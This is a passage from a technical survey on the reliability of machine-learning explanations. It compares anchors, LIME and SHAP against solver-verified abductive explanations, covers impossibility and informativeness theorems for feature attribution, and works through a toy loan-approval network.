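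*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to a network's training objective, so that developers can control how much the explainers differ. Greater agreement may spare users some confusion, but it is not evidence that the shared explanation is right. Many users currently have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, respondents described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

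### Asking for a counterexample

The sufficiency check used in abductive explanations can also test a set of features chosen by another method. In a single query, a solver looks for an input that agrees with the original on those features but gets a different decision. If one exists, the set fails the check.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran this check on boosted trees rather than neural networks. A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many small decision trees and picks the class with the highest total. Solvers handle it well because each tree contributes one of a few fixed numbers, determined by a few yes-or-no questions about the input.

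The model in their smallest example classifies animals with seven trees of one question each. It labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor for this decision is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. Half the rule is superfluous because the model doesn't use hair or teeth. The rule also leaves out the tail, and the model would label the toad a reptile if it had one.

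The main experiment used models with 50 trees per class, trained on five tabular datasets. LIME scores every feature, so Ignatiev and colleagues set its target size to the number of features in a minimal explanation that their own tool had computed for the same input. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME: not sufficient | Anchors: not sufficient | Anchors: sufficient and minimal |
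|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 17.9% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 13.9% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| german (credit) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The few remaining anchors were sufficient but contained a feature that could be dropped.

Much of the variation between datasets comes from how many features a decision depends on. On the lending data, minimal explanations averaged 1.4 features and anchors 1.3, so a short rule was often enough. On the German credit data, minimal explanations averaged 9.0 features and anchors only 2.2. No decision there had a sufficient set of fewer than three features, so no anchor with one or two features could pass the check.

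These percentages count every rule that has at least one exception, regardless of how often the rule fails. The anchor "x₁ = 1" for the example network has a precision of 0.98, but it counts as a failure just as a rule with a precision of 0.5 would.

### The same check on neural networks

If every feature has finitely many possible values, a program called a model counter can count, exactly or approximately, the inputs that satisfy a rule and how many of those get a different decision. Dividing the second count by the first gives the rule's failure rate when all inputs are equally likely. La Malfa and colleagues report that Narodytska and colleagues used model counting in 2019 to assess anchors for binarised neural networks. The weights and activations of such a network take only two values, so a logical formula can represent it exactly. According to Marques-Silva's summary of the results,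 inputs that satisfied the explanation had a significant likelihood of a wrong prediction.

Even when a rule's precision is computed exactly, it depends on which inputs are counted. If each feature of the example network can only be 0 or 1, four inputs satisfy the rule "x₁ = 1", and the network outputs a refusal for the two with x₃ = 1. The rule's precision is then 0.5, compared with 0.98 when the features vary continuously.

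La Malfa and colleagues checked anchors for networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. Words outside the anchor could vary within a box around the embeddings of their 15 nearest words, or 25 for the convolutional networks. The anchors came from a sampler that used a language model to replace words. These replacements range much more widely than the boxes, so one would expect an anchor that holds under them to hold within the boxes too.

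| Neural network | Texts | Average anchor precision | Anchors that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| fully connected | tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional | film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional | tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Nearly all the anchors failed. The sampler tries a limited number of real words, while the verifier covers the whole box, so some counterexamples may not be sentences anyone could write. La Malfa and colleagues also selected a small sample of 40 representative texts.

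For image networks, Bassan and colleagues compared their method, which merges hidden units to speed up the proof, with anchors and sufficient input subsets (SIS). They used 100 images from each of three datasets. Each pixel outside the explanation could change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the colour photographs.

| Neural network's task | Anchors: sufficient | SIS: sufficient | Time for anchors, SIS and the proven method |
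|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 25% | 22% | 0.6 s, 323 s, 122 s |
| colour photographs | 3% | 0% | 1.2 s, 554 s, 1,181 s |
| traffic signs | 17% | 6% | 0.1 s, 95 s, 10,235 s |

The verifier proved at most a quarter of the heuristic explanations sufficient, even though the permitted changes were tiny. Some of the others may also be sufficient, because a verifier that works with bounds can fail to prove a true statement. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about SIS, which concern a particular masked image and not every small change to the original. A heuristic doesn't always save time, since computing a SIS explanation for a digit took more than twice as long as computing an explanation proven sufficient.

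### Which inputs should count?

A fair objection to all these checks is that anchors guarantee only that the decision will probably stay the same on inputs like those the sampler generates, while a solver may refute a rule with an input that could never occur. La Malfa and colleagues accept that anchors were not designed to be robust in their sense, and Marques-Silva acknowledges the problem of impossible inputs. He defends the strict test by quoting the anchors paper, which describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But Ribeiro and colleagues go on to define anchors by a precision threshold, which permits exceptions. The checks therefore leave the guarantee of anchors intact and refute only a reading of them as sufficient reasons, which the quoted description suggests.

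Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind MAnchors, responded to the objection in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* by ruling out implausible inputs. They learned rules about how features go together, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the marital status is 'married'". They treated each feature in turn as the prediction target and used an optimising solver to search for short rules with no exceptions in the training data. Each rule could have at most five conditions and conclusions in total, and they found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average. They then repeated the check, allowing only counterexamples that obeyed every rule.

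Suppose that such a rule for the example network is that nobody with an income above 0.9 has a debt above 0.9. The input (1, 1, 1) is then impossible, and x₁ = 1 is sufficient for approval on its own, so the anchor "x₁ = 1" passes. x₂ = 1 is still not sufficient, because the rule excludes nothing when income is low and an applicant at (0, 1, 1) would be refused.

Yu and colleagues tested three types of model on 62 tabular datasets, which they made from 24 originals by dividing numerical features into different numbers of intervals. The table shows the average share of correct explanations before and after they added the rules. Only the last column covers neural networks, which were small, with at most 64 units per hidden layer.

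| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The objection was therefore largely right. For the neural networks, about two thirds of all anchors had failed only because of inputs that broke a rule, but 30% still failed when the solver was limited to inputs that obeyed the rules.

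SHAP's lead over anchors in this table isn't evidence that its explanations are better. Yu and colleagues turned SHAP and LIME scores into sets by keeping every feature whose score favoured the decision. This can produce large sets, which are more likely to be sufficient. The set of all features always passes. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that could be dropped.

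The figures with rules may also be too favourable. The average rule was accurate for about 99% of held-out rows, but a counterexample has to satisfy all the rules at once. If each of 2,000 rules fails on 0.9% of new rows, a new row breaks 18 rules on average. These failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but the solver still could not use those rows as counterexamples, even though they are real.

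Background rules also change the proven explanations. An abductive explanation has to hold for fewer inputs, so it can drop features, while a contrastive explanation may have to change more features to reach an input that satisfies the rules. For binarised networks trained on the income data, the smallest abductive explanation shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0, and the smallest contrastive one grew from 1.4 to 2.2. In the example, {x₁} replaces {x₁, x₃} as an abductive explanation, and the contrastive explanation {x₃} grows to {x₁, x₃} because changing x₃ alone can no longer reverse the approval.

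On these small networks, the formal method was faster than the heuristics. An abductive explanation took about 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with 11 seconds for an anchor, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP.

### Repairing a failed explanation

A solver can also repair an explanation that fails the check. The repair algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues applies the deletion algorithm but tries to drop the features that the failed explanation left out before the ones it contained. When it reaches the contained features, fewer others remain to make up for their loss, so they are more likely to stay. For the anchor {x₁} on the example network, the algorithm drops x₂ and returns the abductive explanation {x₁, x₃}.

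For the pit viper, the repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". It keeps two of the anchor's four conditions and drops hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use. It also leaves out venom, the only feature that affects the reptile score. Without venom, this score would fall from 0.029 to −0.0445, but the six conditions keep every other class's score at −0.0537 or below. Another abductive explanation replaces the tail with venom.

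The repaired explanation is sufficient and minimal, but it may not be the closest one to the original. Finding the closest can be as hard as finding a minimum explanation, whereas this algorithm needs only one query per feature. Repairs took less than half a second on average on four of the five datasets and 8.3 seconds on the German credit data.

La Malfa and colleagues repair anchors for text by keeping every word in the anchor and adding as few words as possible until the set is robust. This preserves the original explanation, including its mistakes. In the pit viper example, the same approach would leave hair and teeth in the rule. It may suit a user who wants to know what was missing from an anchor, but the deletion algorithm is better for one who wants a minimal explanation.

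### An irrelevant feature with the largest Shapley value

The checks so far convert scores into sets of features and test the sets. Marques-Silva (2023) makes a more basic criticism of Shapley values, which applies even when they are computed exactly. He argues that a feature should have no importance if it is irrelevant to the decision, meaning that it belongs to no abductive explanation. He gives small functions for which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than the relevant ones.

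One of them, called κ_I5, has four features, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 when feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. The decision being explained is the output 0 at (1, 1, 1, 1).

If features 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, the output is 0 whatever feature 4 is, so {1, 2, 3} is sufficient. Changing any one of these three to 0 changes the output to 1, so every sufficient set contains all of them. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

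To compute the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are 1 and the others are drawn uniformly. By symmetry, v(S) depends only on how many of features 1 to 3 are in S and whether feature 4 is in S.

| Features 1 to 3 already in S | v without feature 4 | v with feature 4 | Contribution of feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
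| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random ordering of the four features, feature 4 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the plain average of the last column:

(3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 11/64 ≈ 0.17

The four values must sum to the output at (1, 1, 1, 1) minus the average output, which is 0 − 3/16. The other three features share the rest equally, so each gets

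(−3/16 − 11/64) / 3 = −23/192 ≈ −0.12

The irrelevant feature thus has the largest absolute value of the four. A different baseline doesn't necessarily help. Setting absent features to 0 instead of averaging over them gives feature 4 a value of 0.25 and the others −0.083 each.

In another of Marques-Silva's examples, a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one gets 0.083. The relevant feature raises the average output in some contexts and lowers it by the same amount in others, so its contributions cancel.

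### Whether this refutes Shapley values

Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they measure something other than relevance. Feature 4 is irrelevant because it makes no difference once the other three features are known to be 1. Its Shapley value also covers situations where the other three are not all known, and there feature 4 makes a large difference. If nothing else is known, learning that feature 4 is 1 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. The function uses feature 4, so the dummy axiom doesn't require a score of zero. Marques-Silva's principle that irrelevant features should have no importance is an additional requirement, which Shapley values were not designed to meet.

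Feature 4 has a positive value, so it pushes the output towards 1 and counts against the decision. The three relevant features have negative values and count in favour of it. A reader who looks only at features that favour the decision would pick out exactly {1, 2, 3}. Marques-Silva instead compares absolute values, as many people do when they sort features by importance.

The defence works for Shapley values as averages, but not for a common way of using them. Someone who reads the top feature in a SHAP chart as the main reason for this output, or as the best thing to change, would pick feature 4. Changing it alone has no effect on the decision, and no minimal change that alters the decision includes it. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values should not be used where trust matters. The examples don't support a conclusion that broad, because they are truth tables with 16 rows, not trained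 models. A ReLU network can compute any such function, so the problem can occur in neural networks, but the examples don't show how often it occurs in practice.

### Scores built from abductive explanations

One possible repair is to keep the Shapley formula but change its value function, so that v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. Each feature's score is then the share of orderings in which adding it makes the set of known features sufficient. For κ_I5, this gives 1/3 to each of features 1, 2 and 3, and 0 to feature 4.

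These scores are always zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. If adding a feature i to an insufficient set S makes it sufficient, the enlarged set contains an abductive explanation that includes i, since S would otherwise have been sufficient already. An irrelevant feature belongs to no abductive explanation, so it never makes a set sufficient and its score is zero. A relevant feature belongs to at least one, and adding it to the other members of that explanation makes the set sufficient, which contributes positively to its score. No other contribution can cancel this, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

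A simpler score, called formal feature attribution, is the share of all abductive explanations that contain the feature. The table compares both scores with the SHAP scores for the example network's approval of (1, 1, 0).

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, uniform background | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| Shapley value of sufficiency | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Share of abductive explanations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

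Both new scores rank debt first because every abductive explanation contains it, whereas SHAP ranks it last. But the new scores don't measure how much any feature changes the network's output, or how likely the decision is to change. Debt would get the same score of 2/3 even if the veto applied to only one applicant in a million.

They also depend on the perturbation domain, much as SHAP scores depend on the background data. If each feature can change by at most 0.9, the explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}. The Shapley values of sufficiency become (1/2, 1/2, 0), so debt goes from the most important feature to an irrelevant one.

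The main practical obstacle is computation. Exact scores require either listing every abductive explanation or checking a very large number of feature sets for sufficiency. For an image network, even a single explanation can take hours to compute.

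## What can a user infer about the model from an explanation?

People usually read an explanation to learn about more than the input it explains. An approved loan applicant may want to know whether taking on debt would put the loan at risk, and a developer may want to know how the model treats similar applicants. Both are asking about the network's output on other inputs. They can infer that output from the explanation only if the method would give a different explanation for a network that behaved differently on those inputs.

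Suppose the bank might be using either the example network g or a second one, q, which replaces the veto with a mild penalty:

q(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 − 0.04·x₃

The penalty in q never exceeds 0.04, so debt alone can't reverse the approval of (1, 1, 0). Its average over uniform data is 0.02, the same as in g.

| For the input (1, 1, 0) | g (veto) | q (mild penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
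| SHAP, uniform background | (0.083, 0.083, 0.020) | (0.083, 0.083, 0.020) |
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.04) |
| Precision of the rule "x₁ = 1" | 0.98 | 1 |
| Abductive explanations | {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| Decision if debt rises to 1 | refuse | approve |

Integrated gradients and SHAP each give the two networks identical scores, so any rule for reading those scores gives the same answer to the applicant's question about debt for both networks, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The gradients differ, but a user who relied on them to predict the effect of large changes would worry about debt in the wrong network.

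### Reading scores as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The paper treats a user's inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model, for example that slightly raising a certain feature raises the output, or that doing so lowers the output. The user sees only the scores and chooses a hypothesis by any rule, including a randomized one.

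Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the scores are complete and linear, as those of integrated gradients and SHAP are, then for every rule

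specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

Two functions of a single feature x, 2x and 4x − 8·ReLU(x − 0.375), show why. Both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 0.5, so completeness fixes the feature's score at 1 for each, regardless of their values elsewhere. The first function is a straight line that rises throughout. The second climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.375 and is falling at the input. A small increase in x from the input therefore raises the first function's output and lowers the second's, even though the scores are the same.

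With several features, a model can be a sum of separate curves, one per feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP then compute each feature's score from its own curve alone. Each curve can therefore have any slope near the input and still produce any desired score, because a bend farther away can adjust the score without changing that slope. For SHAP with background data, the bend has to correct the curve's average over that data instead of its value at one baseline, which is how q matches g.

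The rest of the proof considers two models that get the same scores but fit different hypotheses. The rule picks the second hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so it is right about the model that fits the first hypothesis with probability 1 − p and about the other with probability p. Its worst-case probabilities of being right under each hypothesis can't be higher than these.

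The construction requires a model class that contains functions with a few bends, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. The baseline or some of the background data must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, to leave room for the bends. Integrated gradients with a baseline very close to the input would leave less room.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding changes that would give a person a better outcome (recourse), and detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Even a correct inference about the model would not establish whether a feature is spurious, because a good model may use a feature unrelated to the outcome, as in Haufe and colleagues' blood-pressure example.

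### Why the plain gradient escapes

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. If one function rises at the input and another falls, their gradients there have opposite signs, however the functions bend farther away. In the graph above, the gradient is 2 for the straight line and −4 for the bent one.

This advantage holds only for small enough changes, and how small depends on the model. For any size of change chosen in advance, some function in a rich class rises at the input but starts to fall before the change is complete. At (1, 1, 0), the gradient correctly shows that g doesn't respond to a tiny increase in debt, but it doesn't reveal the veto.

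### Explanations that rule something out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether scores can settle a particular question. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the model's behaviour at all. Their definition starts from what the user already knows, expressed as a class of possible functions, such as all decision trees of depth 3. It then compares two groups within the class:

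1. the functions that give the observed output at the input x
2. the functions that give this output and for which the observed explanation is also valid

We now draw n inputs at random from the data distribution. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over this draw, some function in the first group produces a list of outputs on these inputs that no function in the second group produces. If there is no such list, the user learns nothing from the explanation about the outputs on the sample beyond what the output at x already showed. A method is informative for a class if its explanations are informative for every function in the class, almost every input x and every sufficiently large n. It is fully uninformative if its explanations rule out no list of outputs, however large the sample.

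The gradient and the output at one point together determine a linear function. For decision trees, the gradient is uninformative because a tree's output is constant between its cuts, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at x rules out trees with a cut exactly through x, but for each of those there is another tree with the cut moved slightly to one side that gives the same outputs on the sample.

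### Gradients need a limit on how fast they change

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Given any such function and any finite sample, one can change the function in a tiny neighbourhood of x that contains no sample points, so that its gradient at x matches the one the explanation reports while its outputs on the sample stay the same.

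Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't prevent this. In one dimension, adding (1/m)·sin(m·c·(z − x)) to a function of z changes its slope at x by c but changes its output by at most 1/m, which is tiny when m is large. The proof uses ripples like this one, confined to a small neighbourhood, and keeps the slopes within the bound everywhere.

Gradients become informative if there is also a limit β on how fast they change, so that the gradients at two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. Then, for any change δ,

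|F(x + δ) − F(x) − ∇F(x)·δ| ≤ (β/2)·‖δ‖²

Suppose a network's score is 0.5 and its gradient at the input is zero. The formula then guarantees approval for every change shorter than 1/√β. If β is 1, that covers every input less than 1 away. The network g has no such β, because its slope jumps at the kinks. Rounding off the veto so that the slope goes from 0 to −25 over a width of 0.01 would give a β of at least 2,500 and a guaranteed distance of at most 0.02. The gradient would count as informative whether β was 1 or 2,500. The definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and Günther and colleagues leave that to future work.

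### SHAP and anchors on decision trees

The theorems about SHAP and anchors concern decision trees, not neural networks. SHAP is fully uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Interventional SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. When the data are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each sample point, give it any output, and correct the average in another region without changing any SHAP score.

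The result also holds for additive models in which each component is a tree of unlimited depth, even though SHAP suits additive models particularly well. The SHAP score of feature i is exactly fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ. This score describes fᵢ only at xᵢ, and fᵢ can take any values elsewhere as long as its average stays the same.

SHAP scores become informative when the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so fitting a suitable sample can require all of them. The outputs on that sample then reveal enough of the tree to determine its average output, and a tree with the wrong average can't have the reported scores.

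Dependence between features can make interventional SHAP uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid. For these functions, interventional SHAP is informative when data can fall anywhere in the square. If all the data lie on the diagonal, where the two features are equal, and the functions have an average of zero, it is fully uninformative. The scores then depend partly on cells that contain no data, and one can change the outputs there without changing the output for any real input.

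Anchors with a precision below 1 are also fully uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. For example, if the rule "x₁ ≥ 0.75" has precision 0.98, a tree can still refuse all 100 applicants in a sample drawn from those who satisfy the rule. It can put the 100 in tiny refusal boxes and add another refusal region to bring the total to exactly 2% of the applicants the rule covers. The anchor therefore doesn't exclude any pattern of decisions on the sample.

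The definition is strict because it counts only behaviour that the explanation makes impossible. If the 100 applicants are newly drawn at random from the distribution used to define the anchor's precision, the probability that the network refuses them all is 0.02¹⁰⁰, and a bank could reasonably expect about 98 approvals. The anchor therefore has predictive value, but it is "uninformative" in the sense that it permits no certain conclusion about any sample. Günther and colleagues mention that their framework could be extended to conclusions that hold only with high probability.

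An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. It describes a box with positive probability in which the decision is the same except possibly on a set of probability zero. Every tree consistent with the anchor must give that decision to any sample points in the box. A closest counterfactual, the nearest input with a different decision, is similarly informative because every closer input must get the original decision. For g at (1, 1, 0), the nearest refusal is (1, 1, 0.98), so all applicants at a distance below 0.98 are approved. In practice, search programs usually return a nearby refusal without proving that it is the nearest. Such a counterfactual establishes the decision only at that one point.

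Collecting more explanations doesn't remove the problem, because Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, although for anchors only when the rules don't overlap. Users who want an overall picture often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over many inputs, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* describes how practitioners then discard features with small averages. On uniform data, debt's average in the example network is only about 0.038, yet for 2% of applicants debt alone is enough to cause a refusal.

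### What the result suggests for abductive explanations

Günther and colleagues state no theorem about abductive explanations, but their argument about perfect anchors seems to extend to them. A proof that the feature set S is sufficient guarantees that the network gives every input in the perturbation domain that agrees with x on S the same decision as x. If a random input has a positive probability of falling into this region, some samples will land in it, and every function consistent with the explanation must give them that decision. A rich function class also contains functions that agree with the network at x but decide differently on those samples. The explanation rules these functions out, so it is informative. The probability should normally be positive when the features in S are categorical. In the congressional example, an explanation of three to five votes covers every possible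 voting record with those same votes.

When the features in S are continuous, the region that the proof covers usually has zero probability. For {x₁, x₃}, that region is the line from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). A sufficiently flexible network could refuse every applicant in a random sample and still have {x₁, x₃} as a sufficient set. The explanation would then be uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition, even though it had been proved.

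The explanation still seems useful to the approved applicant, who learns that losing all their savings would not reverse the approval if income and debt stayed exactly the same. This conclusion is certain, and it covers inputs the applicant may care about even though a random draw would never produce them. It is much less useful to someone asking about other applicants. Real data fall between the two cases, because many people may have a debt of exactly zero while few share the same income to the penny.

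A proof can cover a region of positive probability if it allows ranges instead of exact values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines an inflated abductive explanation, in which each feature in the explanation may take any value in a set containing its original value, and the decision stays the same for every permitted combination. For {x₁, x₃}, one such explanation is "x₁ is above 0.5 and x₃ is at most 0.96", which holds for 48% of uniformly distributed applicants.

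The order in which a program widens the ranges can greatly change the result. If it first extends x₃ up to 0.979, the debt penalty can reach 0.475, so x₁ must stay above 0.975 and the rule covers only about 2.4% of applicants. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) presents two methods that address this problem. The simpler one, Onestep, uses an optimiser to push each bound as far as it will go. Twostep first controls how far certain features may expand, which leaves more room for the rest. In tests on support vector machines and neural networks across 12 datasets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases than Onestep's and took about 56% longer to compute.

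*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) also proves that a decision holds throughout a continuous region. It uses Craig interpolation to extract the region from the proof that the input can't change class, so the region need not be a box.

### Are these only worst cases?

One objection to both sets of theorems is that they rely on functions that nobody would train. The proofs of uninformativeness use trees with a tiny leaf around each sample point, or functions with a ripple at exactly the input being explained. Nothing in the procedure used to train a bank's model favors either kind of function. On this view, scores could still be reliable for nearly all models in use.

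Bilodeau and colleagues respond with experiments on neural networks trained on eight datasets. When they used integrated gradients and SHAP scores to infer how the networks behaved, the results were often close to random guessing. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failure doesn't require a model built to cause it. They also prove a result about average rather than worst-case performance, though the average depends on the probability assigned to each model.

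A user also cannot assume that a network is smooth because it was trained on real data. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show that changing one pixel can change a network's decision, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that small changes to an input can alter its gradient map.

Günther and colleagues add that an explanation doesn't rule anything out if the user knows only that the function comes from a rich class, even if the explainer is cooperative and the scores are exact. They conjecture that a function can have useful local explanations at all inputs only if it is already simple.

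The objection is still partly right. Every trained tree has finite depth, and every network has a fixed number of units, so the classes in the theorems are larger than those a well-informed user would consider. Someone who has checked SHAP scores against the behaviour of many similar models may have good reason to trust them, but the reason is the checks, not the scores alone. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where a mistaken conclusion often does little harm, but a refused applicant who acts on one has more to lose.

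### Smoother networks and stability information

The positive theorems suggest using simpler functions and telling the user how simple they are as one remedy. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows a related result for smooth models. Scores that satisfy completeness, sensitivity, linearity and a continuity condition equal the gradient times the input, plus a remainder that is zero when the model is linear.

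The one-feature graph shows how a limit on curvature helps. The average slope between the baseline and the input is 2. If the slope can change by at most β per unit, the slope at the input is at least 2 − β/4, so any β below 8 guarantees that the function is rising there. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a limit on the slope alone is not enough for integrated gradients or SHAP. The bent line, for example, is never steeper than 4 but still falls at the input.

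Günther and colleagues cite findings that networks trained to be robust often have gradients that people can interpret, and that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output changes by at most the distance between two inputs, have explanations with desirable properties. They connect these findings to their theorem on gradients. However, a 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the gradient's size but not how fast it changes, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition by itself. The constraint does guarantee that if an input has a score of 0.5, the decision stays the same within a distance of 0.5 from that input, but this follows from the score and the constraint without any explanation.

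*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most modern architectures use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The gradients of these networks change continuously, but the user still needs a value for β, and the paper describes the exact constants for deep networks as intractable to compute. Verifiers can provide upper bounds, but these tend to be loose for large networks.

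An explainer can report how stable the explanation is near the input instead of restricting the whole function. Günther and colleagues propose giving the user the gradient together with a radius r and a rate of change that holds within distance r of the input x. They prove that this makes gradients informative even for functions whose gradients are bounded but may otherwise change arbitrarily fast.

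For the example network, the gradient at (1, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 0), which explains nothing on its own. It stays zero as long as x₁ + x₂ is above 1 and x₃ is below 0.96, which includes every point of the cube within 0.7 of the input. A user who knows this can conclude that the score is 0.5 everywhere in that region and that the network approves every applicant in it. This proves that the decision is robust there, but for a large network, establishing where the gradient stays zero is about as hard as verifying the decision directly.

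### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on the relevant inputs. They show that repeated runs can outperform complex attribution methods once the question is well defined. In the example, an applicant who wants to know whether a debt of 1 would lead to refusal needs only one run, on (1, 1, 1). Computing exact SHAP scores with 100 background inputs takes 701 runs of the same network and doesn't answer the question.

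To estimate how often a random change would reverse the decision, a user can sample changes and count the reversals, which takes as many runs as estimating an anchor's precision. To establish that no debt up to 0.96 would reverse the approval, the user also needs a limit on the slope, because the output could dip between any two tested values. If the output changes by at most 25 per unit of debt, a score of 0.5 guarantees approval for all debts less than 0.02 away, so 25 evenly spaced runs cover the whole range if each scores at least 0.5.

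This approach becomes impractical when many features can change together. With 25 values for each of ten features, the grid has about 10¹⁴ points. A verifier can sometimes answer the question without a grid by using the network's weights to analyze whole regions of inputs. In that sense, an abductive explanation is the answer to a long series of direct questions.

Direct querying also requires a question precise enough to turn into inputs and access to the model, which a bank's applicants usually don't have. A developer who doesn't yet know what to ask may still find attribution scores useful for choosing which features to test. In the example, though, that developer would have to look beyond the highest-scoring features to find the veto.

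## Is there a middle ground between a sampled estimate and a proof?

Several methods offer more than a sampled estimate but less than a proof over a whole region. Some allow a small share of exceptions, and others prove a statement about fewer inputs or about a modified network.

### Sufficient with high probability

The most direct compromise is to relax the definition of a sufficient set. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features S δ-relevant for the input x if

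P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where z is a random input. Other papers call S a probabilistic sufficient set. The probability is the same as an anchor's precision, for a rule that fixes each feature at its exact value. The claim is about the original network and a stated distribution, which for Wäldchen and colleagues is uniform over yes-or-no features. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) restates the condition as a limit of (1 − δ)/2 on distortion, which is half the mean squared change in the output when the features outside S vary at random.

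On the example network with uniform data, {x₁} is a probabilistic sufficient set for the approval of (1, 1, 0) at δ = 0.95, because the approval holds with probability 0.98 when only x₁ is fixed. Both abductive explanations need a second feature to rule out the remaining 2%.

A drawback of relaxing the definition is that the property is no longer monotone. An example is the approved input (1, 1, 0.97), whose debt is just high enough to halve its score.

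| Features held at (1, 1, 0.97) | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 0.854 |
| x₁, or x₂, or both | 0.98 |
| x₃ | 0.719 |
| x₃ and at least one of the others | 1 |

Fixing x₃ lowers the probability from 0.854 to 0.719. A random applicant usually has no debt penalty, but an applicant with a debt of 0.97 always has one and needs x₁ + x₂ to exceed 0.75 instead of 0.5. At δ = 0.8, the empty set is therefore sufficient and {x₃} is not.

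The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity when it permanently keeps a feature. Suppose it runs on this input with δ = 0.8 and takes the features in order. It drops x₁, since {x₂, x₃} has probability 1. It keeps x₂, since {x₃} alone reaches only 0.719. It then drops x₃, since {x₂} has probability 0.98, and returns {x₂}. But the empty set also meets the threshold, so the result isn't minimal. The algorithm kept x₂ only because fixing x₃, which it later dropped, lowered the probability.

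Going through the features again would fix this case but not every case. Suppose two features each take the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and a model approves if both are 1 or neither is. For the input (1, 1), holding both features gives probability 1, holding just one gives 1/3, and holding none gives 5/9. At δ = 0.5, neither feature can be dropped alone, but both can be dropped together. To confirm that a set is minimal, an algorithm may therefore have to check all of its subsets, not just those with one feature missing.

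### How hard the search is

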